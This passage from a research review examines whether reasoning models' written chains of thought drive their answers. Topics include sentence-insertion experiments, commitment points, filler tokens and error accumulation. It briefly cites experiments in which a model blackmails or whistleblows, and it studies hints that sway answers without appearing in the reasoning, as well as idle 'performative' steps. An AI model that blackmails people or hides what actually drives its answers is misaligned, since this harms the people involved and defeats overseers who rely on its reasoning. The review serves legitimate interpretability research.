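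In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, most off-policy edits changed the outcome very little. On-policy edits had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The researchers suggest that a model tends to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

The advantage of on-policy sentences may come partly from their more specific content, not only from their fit. They often responded to the previous point, for example by calling it speculative, whereas handwritten sentences, such as one telling the model to think more carefully, could appear anywhere in a solution. On-policy sampling also can't test an idea that the model almost never expresses.

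The appendix repeats the comparison on MATH problems, with different results. The table gives the share of inserted sentences that the model ignored and the share after which it changed its plan, judged from the text immediately around each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but continued as before.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, ignored | Blackmail, plan changed | MATH, ignored | MATH, plan changed |
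|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. But on a separate 0-to-5 scale of local effect size, on-policy sentences still scored highest, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The finding that off-policy edits are weak therefore applies to these decision tasks, and it isn't a reason to dismiss experiments that insert text into mathematical solutions.

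A local change of plan also doesn't have to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into solutions, and nearly all of those solutions still reached the correct answer.

### A hint that the trace never mentions

Information in the prompt sometimes steers a solution without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

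They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 rollouts. They repeated this with one more sentence each time to see how much of the hint's influence the text carried. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually over many sentences, with no single decisive one. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint seems to bias many small choices about what to recall or check. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in their hinted traces than in traces without a hint.

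The increase alone is weak evidence for this account. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise towards it, just as the success probability rises on average in traces selected for being correct. An unhinted trace that ended in the same wrong answer might produce a similar curve, and comparing the two would show how much the hint adds. The gradual shape of the increase is more informative, because the hint could have acted through a single false statement instead. The drop in the use of "wait" is also useful evidence because it comes from comparing hinted with unhinted traces.

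Du and colleagues ran a related test in which the hint stayed in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked it who was in the wrong. Without a suggested answer, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with one. The two findings are compatible because, with the hint in the prompt, most rollouts reach the suggested answer from the start, so no step can make that answer much more likely. Removing the hint shows how much influence the written reasoning has by itself.

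### Predicting importance without rollouts

The text of a solution is a poor guide to which steps are consequential, especially when the solution is correct. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict consequential steps from the text of solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its reasoning mode. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better predictors ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum of roughly 61% possible given the noise in the labels. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, compared with a possible 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the statement of the final answer, which is simple to recognise.

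Hidden states may contain more information about which steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They deleted as many steps as they could from correct mathematical solutions, provided that the model, when forced to answer, was still right at least four times out of five and that the remaining text stayed reasonably probable under the model. They then trained probes on the models' hidden states to distinguish the steps that survived from those that were easy to delete.

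| Method | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states, with the full preceding text | 80–84% |
| Probe on hidden states, with the step in isolation | 57–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | at most 60% |

A step's hidden states depend only on the text up to that point, so the probe could make its prediction before the model wrote any more. Several choices make the 80% to 84% accuracy look better than it would be in practice. The researchers left out steps of intermediate importance and reported the best test accuracy each probe reached during training. They also split the data by step rather than by solution, so steps from one solution could end up in both the training and test sets. The comparison with Gemini is uneven too, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and Gemini had none.

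This kind of importance is also closer to forced-answer importance than to counterfactual importance. It covers the text a model needs to state the answer, and that text may not include the plan that led to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting or replacing one step rarely mattered, because the rest of the solution usually contained enough information.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes can also predict a sentence's importance, as measured by resampling, with a tiny fraction of the compute. It argues that the measure is therefore more likely to reflect a real property of the model's computation. But a probe could succeed by recognising the sentence's type, since Bogdan and colleagues found that type can be identified fairly well from hidden states and that average importance differs between types. A stronger test would be whether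 a probe can distinguish the importance of two sentences of the same type, such as the two that began "Alternatively, maybe".

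## When is the answer settled, and what do the later tokens do?

The model that counted the bits of 66666 kept checking its answer after reaching 19. Reasoning models often continue like this for hundreds of tokens. To test whether this text can still affect the answer, researchers first have to locate the commitment point, the position after which one answer stays dominant to the end of the trace.

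### Three measures of commitment

Researchers measure commitment in three ways:

- A forced answer is what the model writes when someone cuts the trace, ends the reasoning and adds a phrase such as "the final answer is".
- Free continuation means sampling rollouts from the prefix and counting which final answers they reach.
- A hidden-state reading comes from a probe that predicts the final answer, or from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state.

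In an invented example, a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, because six numbers are divisible by both.

| Latest line of the trace | Rollouts ending in 47 | Forced answers of 47 | Probe's probability for 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Problem only) | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Plan: count both groups, subtract the overlap | 96% | 10% | 30% |
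| 33 + 20 = 53 | 96% | 5% | 40% |
| Six numbers are in both groups | 98% | 60% | 93% |
| 53 − 6 = 47 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A check of the count | 99% | 99% | 99% |

With a threshold of 90%, the commitment point is at the plan when measured by free continuation, two lines later when measured by the probe, and at the line that contains 47 when measured by forced answers. Free continuations reach the threshold early because this model nearly always carries out the plan correctly. When forced to answer after "33 + 20 = 53", the model mostly gives 53, the latest total in the text. The order can differ on other problems. For example, on a question of fact, a forced answer may be right before the model has written anything.

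Free continuation also requires random sampling. A greedy continuation from any point in a greedy trace reproduces the rest of that trace, so the answer would seem settled from the first token (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *When Does a Language Model Commit?*).

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B A4B) on mathematics problems from MATH500 and the 2025 AIME, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer's first token as a measure of confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most.

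Every trace has a largest rise, so this definition always produces a boundary, but across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In some traces, the model briefly favoured other answers first. On MATH500, these traces were more than twice as long as the direct ones (688 tokens against 306), and separate attempts at the same problem mostly passed through the same temporary answers.

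The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. On the benchmark where Gemma reached the boundary earliest, 87% of its reasoning tokens came afterward.

The choice of traces affects these figures. Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the model was wrong without reasoning and if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. The first condition removes problems the model can answer without reasoning, so the share of tokens after commitment would probably be higher across a whole benchmark. The second removes nearly all failed attempts, so the results describe how the model settles on right answers, not wrong ones. They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can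 both begin with "4". This applied to 57% of Gemma's AIME traces.

To test whether the later text matters, they cut AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b at the boundary and forced an answer. It matched the answer from the full trace in every case. They then altered some numbers in the text by up to 5 and forced an answer again. The table shows how often the original answer survived.

| Share of numbers altered | Alterations before the boundary, later text removed | Alterations after the boundary, earlier text intact |
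|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. Alterations after the boundary left a complete solution in place, while alterations before it left the model with a damaged solution and no room to repair it. The later text still affects the answer, since altering half of the numbers in it changed 28% of the answers, although some of those numbers were probably restatements of the answer that the model copied.

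### Addition problems, where commitment comes late

Dalton (2026) got a very different result on addition in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from successive stages of its training each solved the same 77 problems with four-digit or six-digit numbers. Dalton cut the 231 traces at natural breaks and had all three versions answer immediately from each prefix.

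Among traces that ended correctly, the accuracy of these forced answers was often high before any reasoning, fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. A related test used 100 problems, mostly with two-digit numbers. The first and last versions answered 99% and 98% correctly without written reasoning. They got only 17% to 22% right when answering two-thirds of the way through a trace, and 89% to 96% right when answering after the complete reasoning.

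Dalton doesn't conclude that the model lost the answer, because a model that has to answer at once partway through a column-by-column addition may give a recent partial result from the text, like the 53 in the invented example. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer from the text even when the right one was available early. On ten problems that two versions could solve without reasoning, Dalton gave them a complete trace with a wrong result. One version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the other seven times.

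Dalton counts an answer as settled only if the forced answer is correct at that point and at every later one. By the halfway point, the answer was settled in 0% to 19% of traces, depending on the length of the numbers, which version wrote the trace, and which version read it. By 80% of the way through, it was settled in only 0% to 44%.

### Task, model or definition?

The definition accounts for part of the difference. Under Dalton's rule, if a forced answer late in the trace is wrong, the correct ones before it don't count. If each forced answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, only 60% of traces would have ten correct answers in a row. Scalena and colleagues also compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, whereas Dalton compares it with the correct sum and includes traces whose final answer was wrong.

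However, a strict rule for when an answer is settled doesn't always place that point late in the trace. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They forced a choice between the four directions at many points in each trace and counted a move as settled from the point after which the preferred direction stayed the same.

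| Study | Model | Task | Rule for commitment | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Mathematics, logic, science | Largest rise in confidence | 13–23% of tokens |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics, logic, science | Largest rise in confidence | 43–68% of tokens |
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Moves in a grid | Preferred move never changes again | Median 49% of the trace |
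| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Addition | Correct at every later cut | 0–19% of traces by halfway |

In the grid, gpt-oss-20b changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and the changes gradually became less frequent. On the other benchmarks, the same model usually settled in one sentence, so whether the boundary is sharp must depend on the task as well as the model. When the text included a clear statement of the chosen move, the forced choice had typically settled 523 tokens before that statement.

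Problem selection also matters, because Scalena and colleagues removed every trace for which the model was right without reasoning. Those are the traces in which an early correct answer can disappear and return, so much of Dalton's U shape could not have appeared in their data.

A commitment point given as a percentage of the trace also depends on how much the model writes after reaching its answer. Suppose two models reach an answer after 300 tokens. If one stops there and the other writes 2,700 more tokens to check it, their commitment points are at 100% and 10%. Olmo's developers trained the Instruct version to be brief, so its commitment point may be late partly because it writes little after finishing the calculation.

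Difficulty also makes a large difference. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b using probes, forced answers and a second language model that read the text and judged whether it already pointed to an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could identify the answer from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, though for gpt-oss-120b the second model's progress matched the other two less closely. Smaller DeepSeek models needed more of the trace before a probe could predict their answers to the MMLU questions.

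Scalena and colleagues report that the model family matters more than difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model can answer without reasoning. Overall, an answer tends to settle early when the model could nearly give it without reasoning, and late when it depends on intermediate results the model has written down.

### How far ahead does the model plan?

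Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens before its statement an answer becomes dominant. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even, in five lines that end with a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they computed the probability of each verdict as the next piece of text and took

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The answer counts as settled at the first token where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and never changes sign afterwards. A δ of 2 means an 88% probability of yes if yes and no are the only possible verdicts.

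In three versions of this task, the verdict appeared after 41 to 54 tokens on average and was settled 17 to 20 tokens earlier. In a fourth task, which asked whether a + b is greater than c + d, the verdict appeared after only 37 tokens on average but was settled 31 tokens earlier, near the start of the response. This may be because a rough estimate is often enough to compare two sums but never enough to tell whether a sum is even. The measure tracks the model's own verdict, whether or not it is correct. Ten of the 64 comparisons were wrong, and in eight of them the wrong verdict was settled before it appeared. All these leads come from short, greedy responses in a fixed format, and Zhang and colleagues found shorter leads in a stricter replication.

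In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning from a single hidden state. One of their 12 tasks, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In traces from Qwen3-32B, the final-answer probe gave the right answer a probability of about 50% until the last step of the count, when that probability rose to 94%.

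On commonsense questions, probes could partly read the answer from the model's hidden states within the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers with reasoning switched off, so Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague gist and not a plan. Probes also predicted the text only a short way ahead. Even in a model trained on these tasks, their top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well only on tasks where it follows from the length of the problem.

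A probe on one hidden state can miss information that the model has spread over many positions. Boppana and colleagues found that simple single-position probes performed near chance, while probes that combined many positions worked. This probably doesn't explain the Parity result, because the model does little better than guessing when it has to answer without reasoning.

### What the tokens after commitment do

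If researchers find the commitment point by working back from the end of a trace to the last change of answer, the text after that point can't contain another change. When a check overturns the answer, the commitment point falls after that check. Only checks that confirm the answer can come later, so later checking can seem to have no effect. This definition alone doesn't explain why the stretches after commitment are so long. If the forced answer switched at random between two options after each sentence, the last unbroken run would average only about two sentences, far less than the hundreds of tokens that researchers observe.

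An answer that looks settled partway through the reasoning can still change. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of code in Python 3. After DeepSeek-R1 had considered each option, the probe gave 90% to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a question whose right answer was "drive". In five of the six attempts that ended correctly, the hidden states had indicated "walk" when they were read before the model wrote its choice. Six attempts are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

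Sometimes a model settles on a wrong answer early and the later tokens don't change it. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a small vision model had settled on a third of its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of its reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) associates early confidence with shortcut reasoning, in which the model uses the rest of the trace to justify an answer it already favours. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found flawed reasoning in 31 of 83 traces with early confidence and in 2 of 17 where confidence grew gradually. The second group is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

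Much of the later text seems to be repetition or a check that changes nothing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared logit-lens readings with the written text in nine open models. They labelled a step "confabulated" if the reading and the text disagreed about whether the model had reached the answer, while the reading hardly changed. Such steps made up 58% of detected mismatches. Replacing their text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

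Li and colleagues also found that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at one of these steps than at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because the labelled steps may tend to come later, when more of the solution is already written. Their readings track only the correct answer, so they can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one.

A step's wording doesn't show whether it is idle. Scalena and colleagues found "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the boundary. Boppana and colleagues did find a difference between whole traces. On MMLU, 4.5% of DeepSeek-R1's steps contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with only 2.0% when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Such steps are therefore more common when the answer is still open, though some occur when it is already settled.

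### Tests that could show the later tokens are idle

A direct test is to stop the model early, without using the rest of the trace to choose the stopping point. If the later tokens have no effect, accuracy should stay the same. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the answer was final and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b. On MATH500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses occur because the probe fires too early, but they show that nobody can yet remove the later text without losing accuracy. On MMLU, where answers settle early, Boppana and colleagues saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

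Another test compares forced answers with free continuations from the same prefixes. If both give the same distribution of answers, the later tokens have no net effect on the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with false corrections, the free continuations were right far more often than the forced answers, so the later tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Such repairs are easy to miss in ordinary traces. Suppose a model slips in 5% of its attempts and later checks catch half of those slips. The checks then change nothing in 97.5% of traces, yet they raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. To measure the value of the checks, researchers would have to plant errors before the commitment point and let the model continue freely. Dalton suggests a similar test for shortened traces, because pressure to write less could remove a model's chances to recover from mistakes without lowering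 its accuracy on problems where it makes none.

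## Does the meaning of the reasoning text matter, or only its presence?

Written reasoning could help a model in three ways:

- **Content.** Later steps use what the text says. After "33 + 20 = 53", the model works with 53 because that is what the line means.
- **State.** The tokens store intermediate results for later steps, but in a code that may differ from their ordinary meaning.
- **Computation.** Every extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is.

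More than one of these explanations can be true of the same trace, but they lead to different predictions. If only computation matters, a row of dots should work as well as a written solution. If the tokens store state, dots should do worse, but a private code could do as well as English. If content matters, changing a statement in the reasoning should change the answer as a reader would expect.

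### Tokens as stored state

In their State over Tokens account, Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person would write down what they need to continue after the reset, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the work.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, which follow the rule C_n = Σ C_i C_{n−1−i}. A program that has written the first five can use them to compute the next as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Another program could ignore the list and write the same numbers using the formula (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!), so the list can hold the state a program needs without revealing how the program computes the next number.

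This argument is about whether models could use private codes and doesn't establish that they do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human language may lead models to store state in a form close to the text's ordinary meaning.

Training can at least give a word a function unrelated to its meaning. In data from a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's training, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, and starting a response with it prompts the model to reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that after researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, "Chicken" prompted reasoning too. This is weak evidence about how models store intermediate results, because the word acts only as a cue here.

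### Dots in place of reasoning

The cleanest test of the computation hypothesis replaces the trace with filler tokens, which are the same for every problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model from scratch to decide whether any three inputs in a list add up to zero. Each input was a series of digits, added position by position, modulo 10. With twelve three-digit inputs, models that produced a row of dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy, while models that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

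The dots can help because the model can add a different pair of inputs at each position in parallel, and the next layer can check whether a third input completes the sum. But a dot can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, so filler allows more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler can still compute only functions in TC⁰, the class computable by circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can also take majority votes. Composing a long series of permutations is probably outside this class, so dots shouldn't be enough for it.

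Training the model to use filler dots was also difficult. It succeeded when half of the training examples contained written solutions that split the task into independent parts. With training on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% for fourteen inputs. Training on solutions whose steps depended on earlier steps almost never taught the model to use dots.

Tests in 2023 found no benefit from filler in Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but some larger models now benefit from it without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, had two large open models answer immediately, with or without filler between the question and the answer.

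| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

Copying the key-value cache at the filler positions from one question into another tests whether those positions carry useful results. In one test, both questions required adding the same number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, but the facts differed. With 100 dots, the answer to the question that supplied the cache typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The hidden states at the dots therefore affect the answer, though they rarely determine it alone, probably because the model can still read the original question.

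Extra computation doesn't explain every gain. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and digits of pi. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when the prompt had five or ten. Without examples, some filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from attending to any earlier text. That filler couldn't process the question, so it must have helped in some other way. The researchers also note that filler yields lower accuracy than written reasoning.

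### Training on traces from other problems

Another way to separate meaning from presence is to train a model on traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check them. In the "swapped" training set, each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace.

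| Test mazes | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Another type without loops | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Cave-like, with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

When models were trained on mazes with loops instead, those given swapped traces solved 89.1% of mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for those given correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the first swapped-trace model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of its correct solutions had a valid trace.

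Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces and recovered as the share approached 100%. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. A possible reason is that a model trained on correct traces learns to read the path from its own trace, so an error in the trace makes the answer wrong, while a model trained only on swapped traces has to work from the maze. A model trained on a mixture may rely on a trace that belongs to another maze.

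It is less clear why the swapped traces helped at all. They may act as filler, or learning to predict search steps may teach the model something about grids. Training with strings of dots as long as the traces would help separate these explanations.

A follow-up by an overlapping group found that irrelevant traces fail when a problem needs many dependent steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces swapped between synthetic word problems. These models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, compared with 99% for a model trained on correct traces. On problems longer than any in training, they scored 16% to 17%, close to the roughly 15% they would get by always answering zero. This is consistent with the limit on how many sequential steps a model can perform in one pass. A model may be able to do more of the work in parallel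 when finding a path through a maze.

The written results don't have to form a valid solution. A model trained on traces with 10% of their tokens shuffled reached 60% accuracy on the longest problems, compared with 58% for a model trained on clean traces, even though none of the first model's own traces passed the checks. Shuffling 30% of the tokens reduced accuracy to 28%.

### Wrong numbers and broken order

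Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied which parts of a training trace matter for a model that can already process English and do arithmetic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from another model and altered the traces in different ways.

| Training traces | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
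| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that structure matters far more than content. The smaller differences are uncertain because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one extra right answer on each would raise the average by about 1.5 points. The losses from broken structure are too large to be explained by a few extra right or wrong answers.

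The sudden collapse in performance as the share of randomised digits rises from 70% to 100% suggests another interpretation. If each digit has a 70% chance of random replacement, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%, so a model that learned these odds would still rank the right digit first. When every digit is randomised, all ten are equally common and the model can't learn which is right. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, but shuffled steps train the model to make a consistent mistake. After that training, more than 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The difference between corrupting digits and shuffling steps may therefore depend as much on whether the errors are random or systematic as on whether they affect content or structure.

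Fine-tuning on traces in which every step was replaced with text from other problems also left this model worse than it was without fine-tuning, whereas swapped traces helped the maze models. But Li and colleagues combined steps from many problems in one trace, while each swapped maze trace was internally coherent. Their model could also reason before the training, so the training could damage an ability it already had.

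*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) varies the correctness of the reasoning trace and the final answer separately across 361 fine-tuning setups. According to its title, later reinforcement learning can repair the damage from corrupted fine-tuning.

### Bad examples and altered traces are different tests

Training a model on corrupted traces tests how errors in the examples affect what it learns. This training changes the model's weights, and the model then writes its own traces. Altering a trace while a trained model is solving a problem doesn't change the weights, and tests whether the model's answer depends on that text.

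Training a model on altered traces and editing the trace it writes are different tests, and a result from one doesn't settle the other. A maze model trained on swapped traces can succeed without using the content of its trace, but a model trained on correct traces may still depend on every step. If changing a number in a model's trace changes its answer, the model didn't necessarily need correct numbers in its training examples.

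The effects of altering numbers in reasoning text can differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues randomised half the digits in their model's training traces, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers that came before a trained model's commitment point, and most of its forced answers changed. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and measures differ, but they illustrate how a model can learn from noisy examples and still rely on the numbers it writes.

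Tests on trained models also measure different things. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all natural language from finished mathematics traces and shuffled the remaining lines, and models still gave the right answer 83% of the time. Inserting false answers three times as often as the true one made no difference. Because these traces already contained the answer, the experiment tests whether a model can find a result, not whether it needed the words to produce it.

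A correct answer after a corrupted trace does not prove that the model ignored the text, because it may have detected the error and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such recoveries and tests models on newly written versions of GSM8K problems to check whether memorised answers could explain the recoveries.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of written text. One such design, COCONUT, uses the model's final hidden state at each reasoning step as the next input, without converting it to a token. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in text or in five such vectors. They then swapped the reasoning between MMLU questions.

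| Model | Accuracy, text swapped | Accuracy, vectors swapped | Answers changed (text, vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 53%, 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73%, 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62%, 11% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 75%, 23% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders. That is convincing for these questions, but the models had learned to use the vectors on artificial logic puzzles. MMLU mostly tests recall, so there may have been little for the vectors to store. A written trace can also state an answer outright, and swapping in such a trace from another question gives the model that question's answer to copy.

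A second test measured whether shifting the hidden states changed how the models responded to harmful requests. Shifting the hidden states of the written reasoning worked in 50% to 58% of cases for the two Llama models, compared with at most 5% for the vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

Whether the vectors matter seems to depend on the task. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested COCONUT and a similar design, CODI, in two smaller models. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any vectors. On arithmetic word problems, they needed at least some of them. When the models answered these problems correctly, the researchers could find the expected steps in the vectors 65% to 93% of the time. For a problem about three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, they found 30, 40 and then 70.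 The search considered ten candidate tokens per vector, so some matches may be chance.

Storing the right intermediate results didn't necessarily make the models more accurate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in vectors or reason in text, so all three modes had the same training data. On arithmetic, reasoning in vectors was clearly more accurate than answering immediately in only one of four models, by 5.9 points. Reasoning in text was more accurate than reasoning in vectors in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

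## Do errors add up with length, or are they repaired?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer, even though later steps build on a wrong result as readily as on a right one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that language models are unreliable on long outputs because every additional token is another chance to ruin the solution.

### Equal risk at every token

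Suppose each token is fatally wrong with probability e. A trace of n tokens then avoids every fatal error with probability

(1 − e)^n.

In an example from *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), each token has an independent 1% chance of error, so a 100-token trace has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the length at which the success rate drops to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) for an accuracy of p per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step falls to a 50% success rate after 69 steps, and one with 99.9% after 693. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

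The formula assumes that every token has the same risk of error, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the model never repairs an error. It can still fit success on long traces if e is very small. For example, an e of about 0.007% would give a 50% success rate over 10,000 tokens. The assumptions therefore need to be tested separately. The first already looks doubtful, because a few improbable tokens accounted for most of the cliffs in Llama-3.2-1B.

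### Two error rates

Arbuzov and colleagues replace the single rate with two. A trace has k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge and have an error rate of e_key. The other n − k tokens have a much lower rate, e_non. The chance of success is then roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

The table applies both models to a trace of 1,000 tokens.

| Key tokens | Error rate of key tokens | Error rate of other tokens | Chance of no fatal error |
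|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal risk) | – | 1% | 0.004% |
| 90 | 1% | 0.001% | 40% |
| 32 | 1% | 0.001% | 72% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 90% |
| 90 | 11.1% | 0% | 0.002% |

The first and last rows both assume ten expected errors per trace, but in the last row they all occur on the key tokens. The chance of success there is slightly lower, so concentrating the risk doesn't help by itself. The middle rows do better because they assume far fewer errors in total.

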